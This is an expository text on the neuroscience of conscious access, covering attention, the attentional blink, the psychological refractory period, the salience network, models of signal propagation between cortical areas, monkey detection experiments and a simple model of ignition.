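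The two axes of the grid, stimulus strength and attention, also affect each other, since a strong stimulus tends to attract attention. This makes it hard to present a strong stimulus that receives no attention at all, so experimenters usually have to give subjects a demanding task to keep their attention away from it.

Strength and attention may still not be enough for conscious access. Dehaene and colleagues add that small groups of neurons must represent the feature explicitly. For example, the neurons of the primary visual cortex collectively hold all the information needed to recognize a face, but people do not consciously see a face as a face unless the areas that extract faces are intact.

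### Attention as a necessary condition

Cohen and colleagues define attention as the mechanism that lets the brain process some information more thoroughly than the rest. They argue that attention is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

There is strong evidence that attention is not sufficient for awareness. GY attended to a target without seeing it, and several experiments show that attention increases the influence of masked images on later responses. An image can even attract attention while continuous flash suppression keeps it out of awareness. This method hides an image shown to one eye by showing changing patterns to the other.

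Whether attention is necessary is more controversial. Several researchers, among them the neuroscientist Christof Koch, have argued that people can be conscious of some things without attending to them. The usual candidates are:

- the gist of a scene, for instance that it shows a beach
- a face, animal or vehicle at the edge of vision during another task
- a feature that "pops out" of a display, such as the single red dot among green ones

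In an early experiment, a scene appeared unexpectedly for 30 milliseconds while subjects were busy with a difficult task, and they always got the gist right.

Cohen and colleagues reply that passing one test proves little, because the task may have left some attention over. They propose four tests that hide things from people by occupying their attention. These are inattentional blindness; change blindness, in which people miss a change to a picture if it happens during a blank gap or an eye movement; the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream; and dual tasks, which measure whether people do worse on two tasks at once than on each alone. If any of the four hides a stimulus, seeing it requires some kind of attention. Scene gist failed this standard when later experimenters used harder tasks. People missed it through inattentional blindness and the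 attentional blink, and categorized it less well during a second task. Faces, animals and vehicles failed too. Dehaene called Cohen and colleagues' review convincing in a lecture in February 2026.

Another objection relies on the different effects of attention and awareness. Van Boxtel and colleagues found that attending to an image shortens its afterimage, while being aware of the image lengthens it. Cohen and colleagues accept that attention and awareness are different processes, but point out that their different effects do not show that either can occur without the other. The results from GY and the masking experiments show attention without awareness, but not awareness without attention.

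The argument that attention is necessary for conscious access has two weaknesses. First, the tests depend on what people report, so a person who dimly saw a scene and forgot it before the question came would count as not having seen it. Second, the definition of attention may already include conscious access. Dehaene describes attention as a pyramid of selection processes and writes that consciousness requires selection "or is the ultimate selection". If entry to the workspace is itself a form of attention, nothing could enter without attention, and no experiment could show otherwise.

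An experiment by Marti and Dehaene (2017) offers some evidence for the pyramid. Subjects watched 12 images at a rate of nine per second and reported the one inside a green frame. From recordings of brain activity, a computer program could identify every image in the stream, even those nobody reported. All the images went through the same early processing. When trained on activity at about 170 milliseconds, the program detected a partial, graded boost to a few likely candidates. At about 370 milliseconds, it detected an all-or-none boost to one image, which matched the subject's report even when the report was wrong. The two boosts suggest that the brain narrows the field before selecting one image, though the later boost could reflect choosing an answer more than seeing the image.

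### The attentional blink

The attentional blink shows what happens when two stimuli compete for the workspace. People watch a rapid stream of items and look for two targets. They often miss the second if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, although they see it easily when they can ignore the first. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2009) made the first target so faint that people saw it on only some trials, and the blink occurred only on those trials. This suggests that conscious access to the first target blocks the second, while unconscious processing of the first does not.

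Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene (2005) used EEG to find out where the processing of seen and unseen words diverges. Subjects watched a stream of letter strings containing two targets. The first was either "OXXO" or "XOOX", and the second, three or eight screens later, was a number word such as "CINQ", French for five. On some trials there was no word. Subjects reported which first target they had seen and rated the word's visibility on a scale from "nothing" to "all", using similar hand movements for seen and unseen words. The ratings mostly fell at the two ends of the scale. When subjects missed the word, their ratings were no higher than when there was none.

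EEG waves are named for their direction, P for positive and N for negative, and their order. Dehaene reports that the early waves over the back of the head (P1 at 96 milliseconds and N1 at 180) were the same for seen and unseen words. The two kinds of trial diverged suddenly at about 270 milliseconds, and then differed greatly in a negative wave at about 300 milliseconds (N3) and two positive waves at 436 and 576 milliseconds (P3a and P3b). Another negative wave, at about 350 milliseconds (N4), was present whether or not the word was seen, so the unseen words were processed some way beyond early vision before they were lost.

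The P3b is a late wave, strongest over the top of the head, that the Paris group regards as a marker of conscious perception. The word and the hand movements were so similar on seen and unseen trials that neither can explain the difference in this wave. Some of the late activity may still reflect consequences of seeing the word, such as holding it in mind.

Some researchers also question whether the blink shows that the workspace can hold only one thing at a time. They attribute the blink more to how attention controls the competition between targets and distractors in the stream. If they are right, the blink would be weaker evidence about the workspace's capacity than the Paris group supposes.

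The attentional blink appears to be much longer in infants. In a study by Leroy, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2026), a teddy bear in the middle of the screen attracted the attention of 19 babies aged about three and a half months. A face then sometimes appeared at one side, cueing where another face would follow. On trials when the babies did not move their eyes, their pupils responded to the first face when it came 1,200 milliseconds after the bear, but not at 400 or 800 milliseconds.

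### The psychological refractory period

Unlike the attentional blink, in which people miss the second stimulus, the psychological refractory period only delays their response to it. When people have to respond quickly to two stimuli in close succession, they respond to the second more slowly the sooner it follows the first. The usual explanation is that each task consists of perception, decision and movement, and that only one decision can proceed at a time.

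Suppose, for example, that perception takes 150 milliseconds, the decision 400 and the movement 150, for a total of 700 milliseconds per task. If both stimuli appear at once, the first decision ends at 550 milliseconds and the second can start only then, so the second response comes at 1,100 milliseconds. If the second stimulus appears 300 milliseconds after the first, its decision is delayed by only 100 milliseconds, and the response to it takes 800. With a gap of 900 milliseconds, there is no delay and the response takes the normal 700.

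Sigman and Dehaene (2008) tested this account with EEG and fMRI. Subjects did a number-comparison task, responding with the right hand, and then judged the pitch of a tone, responding with the left. The stimuli were 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds apart. The early wave evoked by the tone always followed it by the same interval, but at short gaps the late positive wave came much later and was more spread out in time. The waves evoked by the number did not change. Only the central stage of the second task was delayed, as the theory predicts. *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period* (Marti, 2011) also describes the delay as confined to the central decision.

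Marti and colleagues obtained both effects in one experiment. Subjects judged the pitch of a tone and then identified a letter, Y or Z, in a visual stream. When the gap between the tone and the letter was short, they sometimes missed the letter and sometimes saw it but responded late. The letter evoked the same brain activity in both cases for about the first 200 milliseconds. Activity then faded at about 300 milliseconds on missed trials, while on delayed trials it became weaker but lasted longer.

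Dehaene attributes the two outcomes to whether the waiting stimulus is erased. In the blink, the next item in the stream masks the second target and erases it before the workspace is free. In the refractory period, nothing erases the stimulus, so the workspace can take it in later.

### Does a person experience a stimulus that is waiting?

If a waiting stimulus is unconscious, people should not notice the wait. Dehaene and colleagues tested this by asking subjects to estimate how long they had taken on each task. Subjects' estimates closely followed their true response times when they had a single task. With two tasks, the true response time for the second rose sharply when the gap between the stimuli was short, but the estimates did not. Subjects also judged that the second stimulus appeared later than it did, at or after the time they finished the first task. Dehaene calls this the blind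 spot of consciousness. But subjects made these judgements after the trial, so they may have experienced the second stimulus on time and later misremembered when it appeared.

Block and Lamme suspect that some experiences never reach the workspace, including some experiences of preconscious stimuli. The best-known evidence comes from a type of experiment that George Sperling devised. Subjects briefly see a display of 8 to 12 items, such as letters, and can name only about four. If a cue after the display tells them which subset to report, they get nearly all of that subset right. Since the cue could have pointed to any subset, the brain must have briefly held information about the whole display. Subjects also say they saw all the letters. Block accepts this and concludes that they experience more than they can report.

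Dehaene and colleagues reply that people overestimate how much they see. In change blindness, people who feel they see a whole scene fail to notice when an important part changes. They may feel this way because they know they can look at any part of the scene at will. Cohen and colleagues add that people confidently report seeing letters when some of the items were not letters. They also cite Matsukura and Hollingworth, who found that the apparent extra capacity depends on extensive practice and on how the display groups the items.

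The two sides agree that information about the uncued letters is present, but disagree about whether subjects experience it. Block's case is stronger for Sperling's displays, where people say they saw every letter, than for the blink, where they give a word the same rating as no word. To claim that people experience a word in the blink, he has to reject the kind of report he relies on for Sperling's displays. Dehaene and colleagues accept subjects' reports about the blink but have to explain away their reports about the displays.

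Sergent and colleagues (2013) found that a cue can also improve reports of a stimulus that has already gone. They flashed a faint striped target for 50 milliseconds and then sometimes drew attention to its location with a cue. The late cue improved judgements of the stripes' orientation, raised d′ and made the target more visible to the subjects. An independent group replicated the effect, and others have extended it to sounds. On the workspace account, the cue brings a preconscious trace into consciousness, which would mean that an experience can begin after the stimulus has ended. Block could reply that the experience was there from the start and that the cue only saved it for the report. The higher d′ shows that the cue did more than make people readier to say "yes", but both explanations can account for it.

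### The salience network and the anterior insula

If entry to the workspace depends on salience, some part of the brain might regulate it. The main candidate is the salience network, which researchers identified with fMRI. Its hubs are the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, the front part of a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain. They respond to many kinds of important event, so "salience" here mainly means relevance.

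The salience network is thought to act on two others that tend to alternate. The default mode network is active when people let their minds wander, and the executive control network when they concentrate on an external task. *Hallucinations* proposes that the salience network is the gatekeeper of the global workspace, and notes that the executive control network closely resembles the frontal and parietal areas that workspace theorists associate with conscious perception.

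Much of the evidence for this role comes from functional connectivity, a statistical relation between activity in two regions that does not show which drives the other. For example, *Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow* reports that in 41 men, the right anterior insula was more active and more strongly connected with the prefrontal areas of the executive control network when a task was absorbing than when it was too easy or too hard. Recordings from inside the skull can provide more evidence of direction, and they show that information consistently flows from the anterior insula to both of the other networks during memory tasks.

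Malcom's *Study Reveals the Gateway to Conscious Awareness* describes two experiments that Zirui Huang, Anthony Hudetz and colleagues published in 2021. In one, volunteers in an fMRI scanner received the anaesthetic propofol until they lost consciousness, and then recovered. Throughout, the team asked them to imagine playing tennis, walking down a path or squeezing a hand, and to actually squeeze a rubber ball. While the volunteers were awake, these tasks activated some brain areas and deactivated others. The deactivations became less frequent as the drug took hold. Once the volunteers were unconscious, the imagery tasks no longer produced activation, and the normal pattern returned when they woke up. Activity in the anterior insula correlated with successful switching between activation and deactivation.

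In the other experiment, subjects were awake. A face appeared for about 30 milliseconds, followed by a high-contrast mask, and the subjects said whether they had seen a face. They were more likely to see it if activity in the anterior insula was high when the face arrived. Huang and Hudetz conclude that the anterior insula could be a gate for conscious awareness, and Hudetz suggests that it may act as a filter that lets only the most important information through.

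The results support a gate better than a filter. A filter has to treat stimuli differently according to their importance, and neither experiment varied how important the stimuli were. Activity that is already high when a face arrives cannot contain information about that face, but it could make the brain more receptive to whatever comes next. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* classifies arousal, attention and expectation before a stimulus as preconditions of an experience, separate from the activity that constitutes it. The insula's activity before the face fits the description of a precondition.

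The face experiment also leaves open whether high insula activity improves sight or only makes people readier to say "yes". When the alpha rhythm, an EEG oscillation of about 10 cycles a second, is weak before a stimulus, people report more stimuli but also have more false alarms, and several studies have found little change in d′. A higher hit rate after high insula activity could also come from a greater readiness to say "yes", and only the false-alarm rate can rule that out.

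One result hints that the anterior insula may also help determine what people see. *Intracranial spectral amplitude dynamics of perceptual suppression* reports recordings from electrodes in patients' brains during perceptual suppression, in which an image disappears from awareness while still in front of the eyes. Activity in the anterior insula and inferior frontal cortex changed with what the patients perceived, much earlier than activity in visual areas did. The researchers suggest that the signal for conscious perception may start in the anterior insula, but say this needs confirming. The early change might also reflect a shift of attention that made the image disappear.

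The evidence so far suggests that the salience network changes the state of the brain, and with it the chance that a stimulus gets in, but does not show that the network selects which stimulus gets in. To test that, experimenters could show two faint images at once and check whether activity in the insula predicts which one a person sees. To show that the insula is a cause, they would also need to interfere with it. Huang told The Debrief that such interventions should come next, and suggested transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to disturb activity in a patch of cortex.

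## How a signal travels from sensory to frontal cortex

A signal that has entered the primary visual cortex (V1) must pass through several more areas to reach the prefrontal cortex. If each area responds more weakly than the one before, the signal dies out. If each responds more strongly, activity keeps growing and soon no longer reflects the stimulus.

The gain of a stage is the size of its response divided by the size of its input. In a simple chain the gains multiply, so a modest difference at each stage becomes a large one at the end:

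| Gain at each stage | Signal after 4 stages | Signal after 8 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 207% | 430% |

*Transient Signal Propagation in Heterogeneous Networks under Various Inputs* (2025) finds the same rule for chains of unequal areas, where the product of the gains determines whether a signal grows or fades. The response also slows along the chain because each area smooths its input over time. The axons add little delay. At 3.5 metres per second, a speed modellers often assume, a signal crosses 50 mm of white matter in about 14 milliseconds.

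The cortex also contains loops, since about half of the links between areas are feedback connections. If a fraction f of an area's activity returns after each trip around a loop, the total activity is 1 + f + f² + … times the original, which equals 1/(1 − f) when f is below 1. A fraction of 0.5 doubles the original activity, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, activity grows without limit. Loops can therefore make up for weak links, but the closer f is to 1, the smaller the increase in f needed to cause this unlimited growth.

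### Balanced amplification

Most early models of transmission avoided this difficulty by leaving out feedback and treating all areas as identical. Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, instead simulated the 29 macaque areas that Markov and colleagues had injected with tracer. Each area has an excitatory and an inhibitory population, with firing rates rE and rI that change as follows:

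τE × drE/dt = −rE + βE × [IE]₊

τI × drI/dt = −rI + βI × [II]₊

Here IE and II are the total inputs to the two populations, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The time constants τE and τI are 20 and 10 milliseconds, and βE and βI set how steeply firing rises with input. Without input, each rate decays to zero. The inputs are:

IE = (1 + ηh) × (wEE × rE + μEE × S) − wEI × rI + external input

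II = (1 + ηh) × (wIE × rE + μIE × S) − wII × rI + external input

S, the input from other areas, is the sum of their excitatory rates, each multiplied by the strength of its link. The w terms are the strengths of connections within an area, and the μ terms are the strengths of connections between areas. For example, wEI is how strongly local inhibitory neurons suppress excitatory ones. h is the area's position in the cortical hierarchy, from 0 to 1. With η at 0.68, excitatory input counts for 68% more at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom, in line with the gradient in spine numbers.

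When Joglekar and colleagues set μEE to 34 and gave V1 a pulse of input, the response in area 24c, at the top of the hierarchy, was about 10,000 times smaller than in V1. At 36 the network became unstable, and no value in between gave realistic transmission. Deleting the feedback connections removed the sudden jump from weak transmission to instability, which shows that the feedback loops caused it.

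Their solution extends balanced amplification, a mechanism that Murphy and Miller described in 2009 for circuits within a single area. Excitatory neurons in such a circuit excite one another so strongly that their activity would keep growing without inhibition, but they also drive inhibitory neurons that bring it back down. Because the inhibition takes time to build, the excitatory response grows first.

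In one of the team's examples, a brief input sets the excitatory rate of a single circuit to 1 Hz, or one spike per second, and the inhibitory rate to 0. With the strength of the excitatory connection (wEE) at 4.45 and the inhibitory connection (wEI) at 4.7, the equations give an excitatory rate that rises to about 2.2 Hz and then decays. When both connections are stronger, at 6 and 6.7, the rate peaks at about 5.5 Hz and still decays. If only the excitatory connection were stronger, the rate would grow without limit.

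The connection matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. In a network with a normal matrix, a signal can only fade or grow exponentially. In a non-normal network, one pattern of activity can feed another that then dies away. Here a small excess of excitation over inhibition drives a larger rise in both. Real circuits are always non-normal, because each neuron either excites its targets or inhibits them.

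Joglekar and colleagues applied the same principle between areas. They raised μEE from 33.7 to 51.5 and balanced it by raising local inhibition, wEI, from 19.7 to 25.2. The table shows the peak rise in firing rate after the same pulse to V1, in Hz:

| Area | Weak amplification | Strong amplification |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 100 | 100 |
| V4, middle of the visual hierarchy | 3.6 | 66 |
| TEO, temporal lobe | 1.1 | 38 |
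| 9/46d, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.056 | 5.8 |
| 24c, anterior cingulate cortex | 0.006 | 1.0 |

Balanced amplification improved transmission to the prefrontal and cingulate areas by a factor of 100 or more. Even so, the prefrontal response was only about 6% of the response in V1, and V1 was responding far more strongly than it would to a faint patch of stripes. Balanced amplification lets a weak signal reach the front of the brain, but something else has to amplify it there.

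### Which route the signal takes

The team also built a version with individual spiking neurons, 1,600 excitatory and 400 inhibitory in each area. With weak amplification, a pulse to V1 spread only along a chain of visual areas towards the temporal lobe, where the links are stronger than average. With strong amplification it reached about 16 of the 29 areas, including several in the prefrontal cortex.

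The order in which areas responded helps show whether the signal travels over weak long links or chains of shorter ones. Of the explanations Joglekar and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted the arrival times was a rule that discards the weakest links and sends the signal along the shortest path through the rest. In the rate model, removing the weakest links until only half of the connections remained also made little difference to transmission. Both results favour chains of shorter links, although the model does not rule out a special role for weak links that contact a small but influential group of cells.

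Feedback made the network unstable in the rate model, but it helped carry the signal forward in the spiking model. Without it, even strong input to V1 no longer reached the prefrontal cortex.

The simulated signal moved faster along the route to the temporal lobe than along the visual route to the parietal lobe. In recordings from monkeys, the parietal route is faster. Joglekar and colleagues attribute the error partly to the model leaving out the parietal route's thicker, better insulated axons. The model also leaves out the thalamus.

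### Does the cortex work this way?

Lima, Shimoura and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, rebuilt the simulations in different software and reproduced the main result, including the roughly 100-fold signal loss that remains with strong amplification. To match one of the original graphs, they had to stop firing rates from falling below their background level, a rule that appeared in the original code but not in the article. They also found the right balance harder to achieve than the original paper suggests. With strong amplification and synchronized firing, some starting values for the random numbers produced runaway activity resembling an epileptic seizure, and with others the signal didn't reach the higher areas. Lima and colleagues suggest that a real brain would need regulation to stay in balance,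 perhaps from neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the excitability of many neurons at once).

In a living cortex, activity fades within tens of milliseconds in sensory areas but lasts hundreds of milliseconds in association areas. The strong amplification that Joglekar's team used for good transmission also erased this difference. Li, Li and Wang (2025), in *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, kept the difference and still transmitted signals reliably in a model of 55 cortical areas of the marmoset, a small monkey. The coupling in their network is just below the strength at which the network would become unstable. The time constants of its areas run from about 50 to 250 milliseconds, and a pulse to V1 still reaches the prefrontal cortex.

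Li and colleagues compared their model with recordings from an earlier experiment, in which researchers used light to activate a patch of motor cortex in an awake marmoset while 64 electrodes recorded from the surface of its brain. Across areas, the model's peak responses correlated with the recorded ones at 0.82, although the team had not tuned the model to these data. The test involved one animal, and the signal began in motor cortex, so it provides little evidence about how the signal from a faint image travels forward from V1.

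Other recordings also place the cortex near the edge of stability. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that each spike triggers 0.98 further spikes on average. By the loop formula above, one extra spike would start a cascade of about 50 spikes in total.

Evidence for balanced amplification comes mostly from within single areas. *Active filtering* (2025) reviews studies that found strong excitation among neighbouring cells in the visual cortex of rodents and monkeys, after earlier experiments had given contradictory results. *Primate neocortex performs balanced sensory amplification* (Pattadkal, Zemelman and colleagues, 2024) bases the claim in its title on simultaneous recordings of many individual neurons.

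How the cortex stabilizes its long-distance connections is less clear. In the Joglekar model, the extra inhibition comes from local inhibitory neurons acting more strongly on their neighbours. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, which simulates the macaque visual areas, stays stable because long-range axons form stronger synapses on inhibitory neurons than on excitatory ones. Experiments in the mouse visual cortex support this, at least for feedforward connections. By contrast, *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* assumes that feedforward axons favour excitatory neurons, which helps activity reach the association areas. These models disagree about feedforward connections, and only measuring which cell types the long axons contact in primates will show which model is right.

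### Volleys and firing rates

A firing rate is an average, so the same rate can describe spikes that arrive together or spread out over time. Suppose that each spike a neuron receives raises its voltage by 0.5 millivolts, that it needs a rise of 15 millivolts to fire, and that its voltage leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If 30 spikes arrive together, the neuron reaches its threshold. If the same 30 are spread evenly over 100 milliseconds, the leak keeps the rise to about 3 millivolts, and the neuron does not fire unless other input has already brought it close to threshold.

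In synchronous propagation, the signal is a volley, a group of spikes that arrive within a few milliseconds of one another. Diesmann, Gewaltig and Aertsen showed in 1999 that a volley with enough spikes, close enough together, becomes tighter as it passes from one group of neurons to the next, while a volley that is too small or too spread out fades.

In asynchronous propagation, the signal is a change in a population's firing rate, and individual spikes are not synchronized. This requires background noise, which keeps neurons at different distances from their firing thresholds, so that a slightly stronger input makes slightly more of them fire. Without this noise, neurons with the same input would tend to fire together or not at all.

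In 2005, Vogels and Abbott simulated sparse, randomly connected networks to test whether a network's own irregular activity could supply the noise. When they strengthened selected synapses to create a path through the network, changes in firing rate travelled accurately through up to six layers, but volleys did not propagate reliably. Several signals could also travel along different paths at once.

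Kumar, Rotter and Aertsen argued in 2010 that volleys and rate changes are two ends of a continuum, and that the network's properties determine where a signal falls between them. Joglekar and colleagues' spiking model fits this view, since strong balanced amplification carried both a 150-millisecond pulse of unaligned spikes and a 10-millisecond burst of aligned ones to the prefrontal cortex. The volleys needed stronger connections, and Lima and colleagues saw the runaway activity with volleys. Experimenters have observed both kinds of propagation, but neither the recordings nor the simulations show which one brings a faint image to awareness.

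### Cascades on the human wiring diagram

Researchers studying people lack tracer data, so they have used simpler models. Mišić, Betzel and colleagues (2015) borrowed theirs from research on how ideas spread through social networks. In their model, each brain region is either inactive or active, and it becomes active once active regions account for a large enough share of its total connection strength. With a threshold of 30%, for example, a region with a total connection strength of 10 becomes active when its connections from active regions add up to at least 3.

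Researchers started cascades at chosen regions of a brain network reconstructed from diffusion MRI. *Twitter Meme Mapping Method Reveals Neural Networks for Higher Cognition* (Neuroscience News) reports that hub regions and a backbone of core pathways helped the cascades spread early on. Two cascades of the same kind could speed each other up, and two competing ones tended to meet in association areas that receive input from several senses. The global neuronal workspace (GNW) theory requires roughly this kind of meeting point.

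The model achieves this partly by leaving out the attenuation problem. Once a region is active, it stays fully active however weakly its neighbours drove it, so a cascade can stall but cannot weaken along the way. The model also has no inhibition, and therefore no risk of runaway activity. The simulations show which routes the anatomy favours, but not whether a faint signal would reach the end of them. The method is not specific to consciousness research, and Worrell, Rumschlag and colleagues (2017) applied a spreading model of this kind to the fruit fly brain.

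### Where monkeys lose a faint signal

The most direct evidence about where signals fail comes from *The threshold for conscious report* (van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues, 2018), a collaboration between Pieter Roelfsema's group in Amsterdam and Dehaene. They trained monkeys to report a faint circle that appeared on half of the trials. The circle came on for 50 milliseconds while the monkey fixed its gaze on a point. The monkey then waited 450 milliseconds before moving its eyes to where the circle had been or, if it had seen nothing, to a small grey dot. Monkeys reported a circle on only about 5 to 10% of the trials without one.

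The team recorded the combined spiking of neurons near each electrode in V1, V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They called a contrast easy if the monkey detected the circle on more than 80% of trials, difficult if it did so on fewer than 40%, and intermediate otherwise. Within each category they compared hits with misses at the same contrast.

Their main measure was the miss fraction, the activity on missed trials as a percentage of the activity on hits during the first 300 milliseconds. A miss fraction that falls from one area to the next means that missed signals lost proportionally more activity on the way than detected ones did, while a constant one means that both lost the same proportion.

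For difficult circles, the miss fraction was 46% in V1 and 14% in V4, so the missed signals were already weaker when they reached V1 and lost a further two thirds of their relative strength by V4. For easy circles, the miss fraction was around 80% in both visual areas (83% in V4) but 22% in the prefrontal cortex. For intermediate circles, it was about 60% in the visual areas and 33% in the prefrontal cortex. Signals from very faint stimuli therefore tended to fail early, while signals from stronger stimuli that the monkeys missed got through the visual areas and failed later.

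V1 and V4 responded at least as strongly to easy circles that the monkeys missed as to difficult ones that they detected, so no fixed amount of activity in the visual cortex separated hits from misses. In the prefrontal cortex, hits produced more activity than misses at every contrast. Van Vugt and colleagues conclude that this area lies at or beyond the stage that sets the threshold for a report.

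Prefrontal sites separated hits from misses more clearly on average, but one site's activity on a single trial predicted the report only slightly better in the prefrontal cortex than in V1. For intermediate circles, the team calculated the probability that a randomly chosen hit would show more activity than a randomly chosen miss, where 0.5 means that the activity carries no information. This probability was 0.71 in both V1 and V4 and 0.74 in the prefrontal cortex.

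### Starting the signal inside V1

Visual signals can reach the higher visual areas by routes that bypass V1, and a weak response in V1 may reflect a loss in the eye or the thalamus. To test the step from V1 to V4 more directly, the team replaced the circle with five electrical pulses through an electrode in V1. Such pulses make a monkey see a phosphene, a small spot of light that isn't there. The team then recorded from V4 neurons that cover the same part of the visual field.

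At every strength of current, V4 responded more on trials when the monkey reported the phosphene. The miss fraction in V4 was 16% for difficult currents, 42% for intermediate ones and 83% for easy ones, much like the pattern with real circles. The variation could not have started in the eye, because the signal did not pass through it. It may still have started in V1, since the same current can make more neurons fire at one moment than at another, and the team did not measure V1's response.

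### The state of the brain before the stimulus

Part of the difference between hits and misses was present before the circle appeared. Van Vugt and colleagues measured pupil size and how fast it was changing, the strength of several brain rhythms, the level of neural firing and the time the monkey took to start the trial. Each measure predicted the outcome only weakly. Combining the best set of them made it possible to tell a hit from a miss with a probability of almost 0.6, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

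Other combinations of the same measures separated two influences, bias and sensitivity. Bias predicted false alarms on blank trials with a probability of about 0.6. When it was high, neurons in all three areas fired more, both before and after the stimulus. Sensitivity predicted hits with as little effect on false alarms as possible. When it was high, neurons responded more strongly to the circle, especially in the higher areas, as if the forward path had a higher gain.

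Van Vugt and colleagues propose that the criterion for a "yes" in signal detection theory is the amount of activity needed to set off ignition. A monkey with more background firing starts closer to that level, so it detects more circles and also reports more that are not there. Nobody could distinguish extra firing from a lower criterion using behaviour alone, because adding a constant to all the evidence has the same effect as lowering the criterion. The recordings favour extra firing, but they do not show that it causes the false alarms.

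### A model with five variables

Dehaene built a small model to test whether one mechanism could produce these results. It has a variable for each of five regions: the lateral geniculate nucleus (the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye), V1, V4, the parietal cortex and the frontal cortex. Each variable follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random fluctuation pulled back towards a resting level. Feedforward connections carry the stimulus upwards, feedback connections run down, and each region excites itself. The links between the parietal and frontal regions are strong enough that activity there sustains itself once it passes a threshold.

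A weak input usually fades into the noise before it reaches the frontal region. A stronger one may reach it but fall just short of the threshold, so activity there rises briefly and dies away. Once the threshold is passed, frontal activity persists, and feedback slightly raises activity in V1 and V4 after the stimulus has gone, as it did in the monkeys. Random fluctuations sometimes cross the threshold without a stimulus, which produces a false alarm. Because these crossings happen at different times, activity averaged over many trials rises gradually, as it also did in the prefrontal recordings.

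The model explains a lot with five variables, but its design includes ignition, so its success shows only that the GNW is compatible with the data. To favour the theory, the model would have to fit better than a rival in which frontal activity only builds up towards a decision about where to look. Both models would predict low frontal activity on missed trials, so that result doesn't distinguish them.

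### Sight or eye movement?

The monkeys' task makes this rival explanation hard to exclude. The recorded prefrontal neurons help to plan eye movements, and they respond to the part of the visual field where the circle appeared. The monkey was about to look there on a hit and at the grey dot on a miss, so one would expect more prefrontal activity on hits from the planned movement alone, even if the activity had nothing to do with seeing the circle.

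Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not separate the regions needed for experience from those needed for access and report. They point to other recordings in which prefrontal neurons represented what a monkey saw even though it did not have to report anything. *Representations of conscious perception in the non human primate prefrontal cortex* reviews several such studies.

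The objection applies most strongly to the low prefrontal miss fractions of 22% and 33%, because a planned eye movement would produce them even if the same visual signal had arrived on every trial. Such planning is less likely to explain the loss between V1 and V4, where neurons respond mainly to what is on the screen, although feedback from an early decision could have contributed. The finding that very faint signals fail on their way through the visual cortex is therefore more secure. To test the later failure, an experimenter could reveal which eye movement means "yes" only after the delay, so that the monkey could not plan it while the signal was travelling.

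*The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* combines recordings from two detection experiments in mice with a small network model of V1, the posterior parietal cortex and the prefrontal cortex. In the model, the late V1 activity that goes with a report needs the prefrontal cortex, but the prefrontal influence passes through the parietal cortex, which can block it. If the primate brain works the same way, a signal that reaches the prefrontal cortex may still fail to produce a report.

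## Ignition, the switch to sustained activity

A person who sees the striped patch can still name its tilt a second later, after the screen has gone blank. Balanced amplification cannot explain this, because the prefrontal response it produces is small and fades soon after the input ends. The GNW explains it with ignition, in which the activity of some workspace neurons jumps to a high level and sustains itself.

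Ignition needs a bistable system, one that can rest in either of two states. A wall light switch, for example, springs back after a light press, but a press past the midpoint flips it, and it stays flipped after the press ends.

### A switch with one unit

The simplest neural version is a single group of neurons that excites itself. The following equation is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any brain:

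τ × dr/dt = −r + 1 / (1 + e^(−(r + I − 0.5)/0.1))

Here r is the group's firing rate as a fraction of its maximum, I is the input from elsewhere, and τ, set to 20 milliseconds, determines how quickly the rate can change. The term −r makes activity decay. The last term, the group's response to its total drive, r + I, follows an S-shaped curve from almost 0 to almost 1, with its midpoint at a drive of 0.5. Because r is part of the drive, the group's own firing helps keep it firing.

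Without input, decay and response cancel at three rates: about 0.007, exactly 0.5 and about 0.993. The low and high rates are stable, but 0.5 is unstable. At a rate of 0.4, the response term is 0.27, so the rate falls towards 0.007. At 0.6, the response term is 0.73, so the rate climbs towards 0.993.

An input I of 0.1 raises the low state to about 0.02 and lowers the tipping point to about 0.33. At an input of about 0.18, the two meet and disappear. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of the states a system can settle into. Above 0.18 only the high state remains, so the rate climbs toward it for as long as the input lasts.

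A brief input may not last long enough. When it ends, the original three points return, and the outcome depends on whether the rate has passed 0.5. For a pulse of 50 milliseconds, the equation gives:

| Input | Time needed to reach 0.5 | Rate when the pulse ends | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Never | 0.02 | Falls back to 0.007 |
| 0.20 | About 170 ms | 0.08 | Falls back to 0.007 |
| 0.25 | About 61 ms | 0.28 | Falls back to 0.007 |
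| 0.30 | About 37 ms | 0.74 | Climbs to 0.993 and stays there |

An input of 0.20 takes so long to trigger ignition because it is just above the bifurcation, where the response barely exceeds the decay. Ignition therefore depends on the input's duration as well as its strength. A lasting input needs to be only slightly above 0.18, while a 50-millisecond pulse needs to be about 0.27.

This would explain why the same patch is visible on one trial and not on the next. A pulse of 0.25 doesn't ignite the unit on its own, but if spontaneous activity elsewhere adds 0.02, the rate passes the tipping point after about 48 milliseconds and the unit ignites, reaching a final rate of 0.993 instead of 0.007. Once the unit has ignited, its final rate no longer depends on the pulse's strength. It stays on until an inhibitory input stronger than 0.18 removes the high state or the neurons tire, though this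 equation leaves out fatigue.

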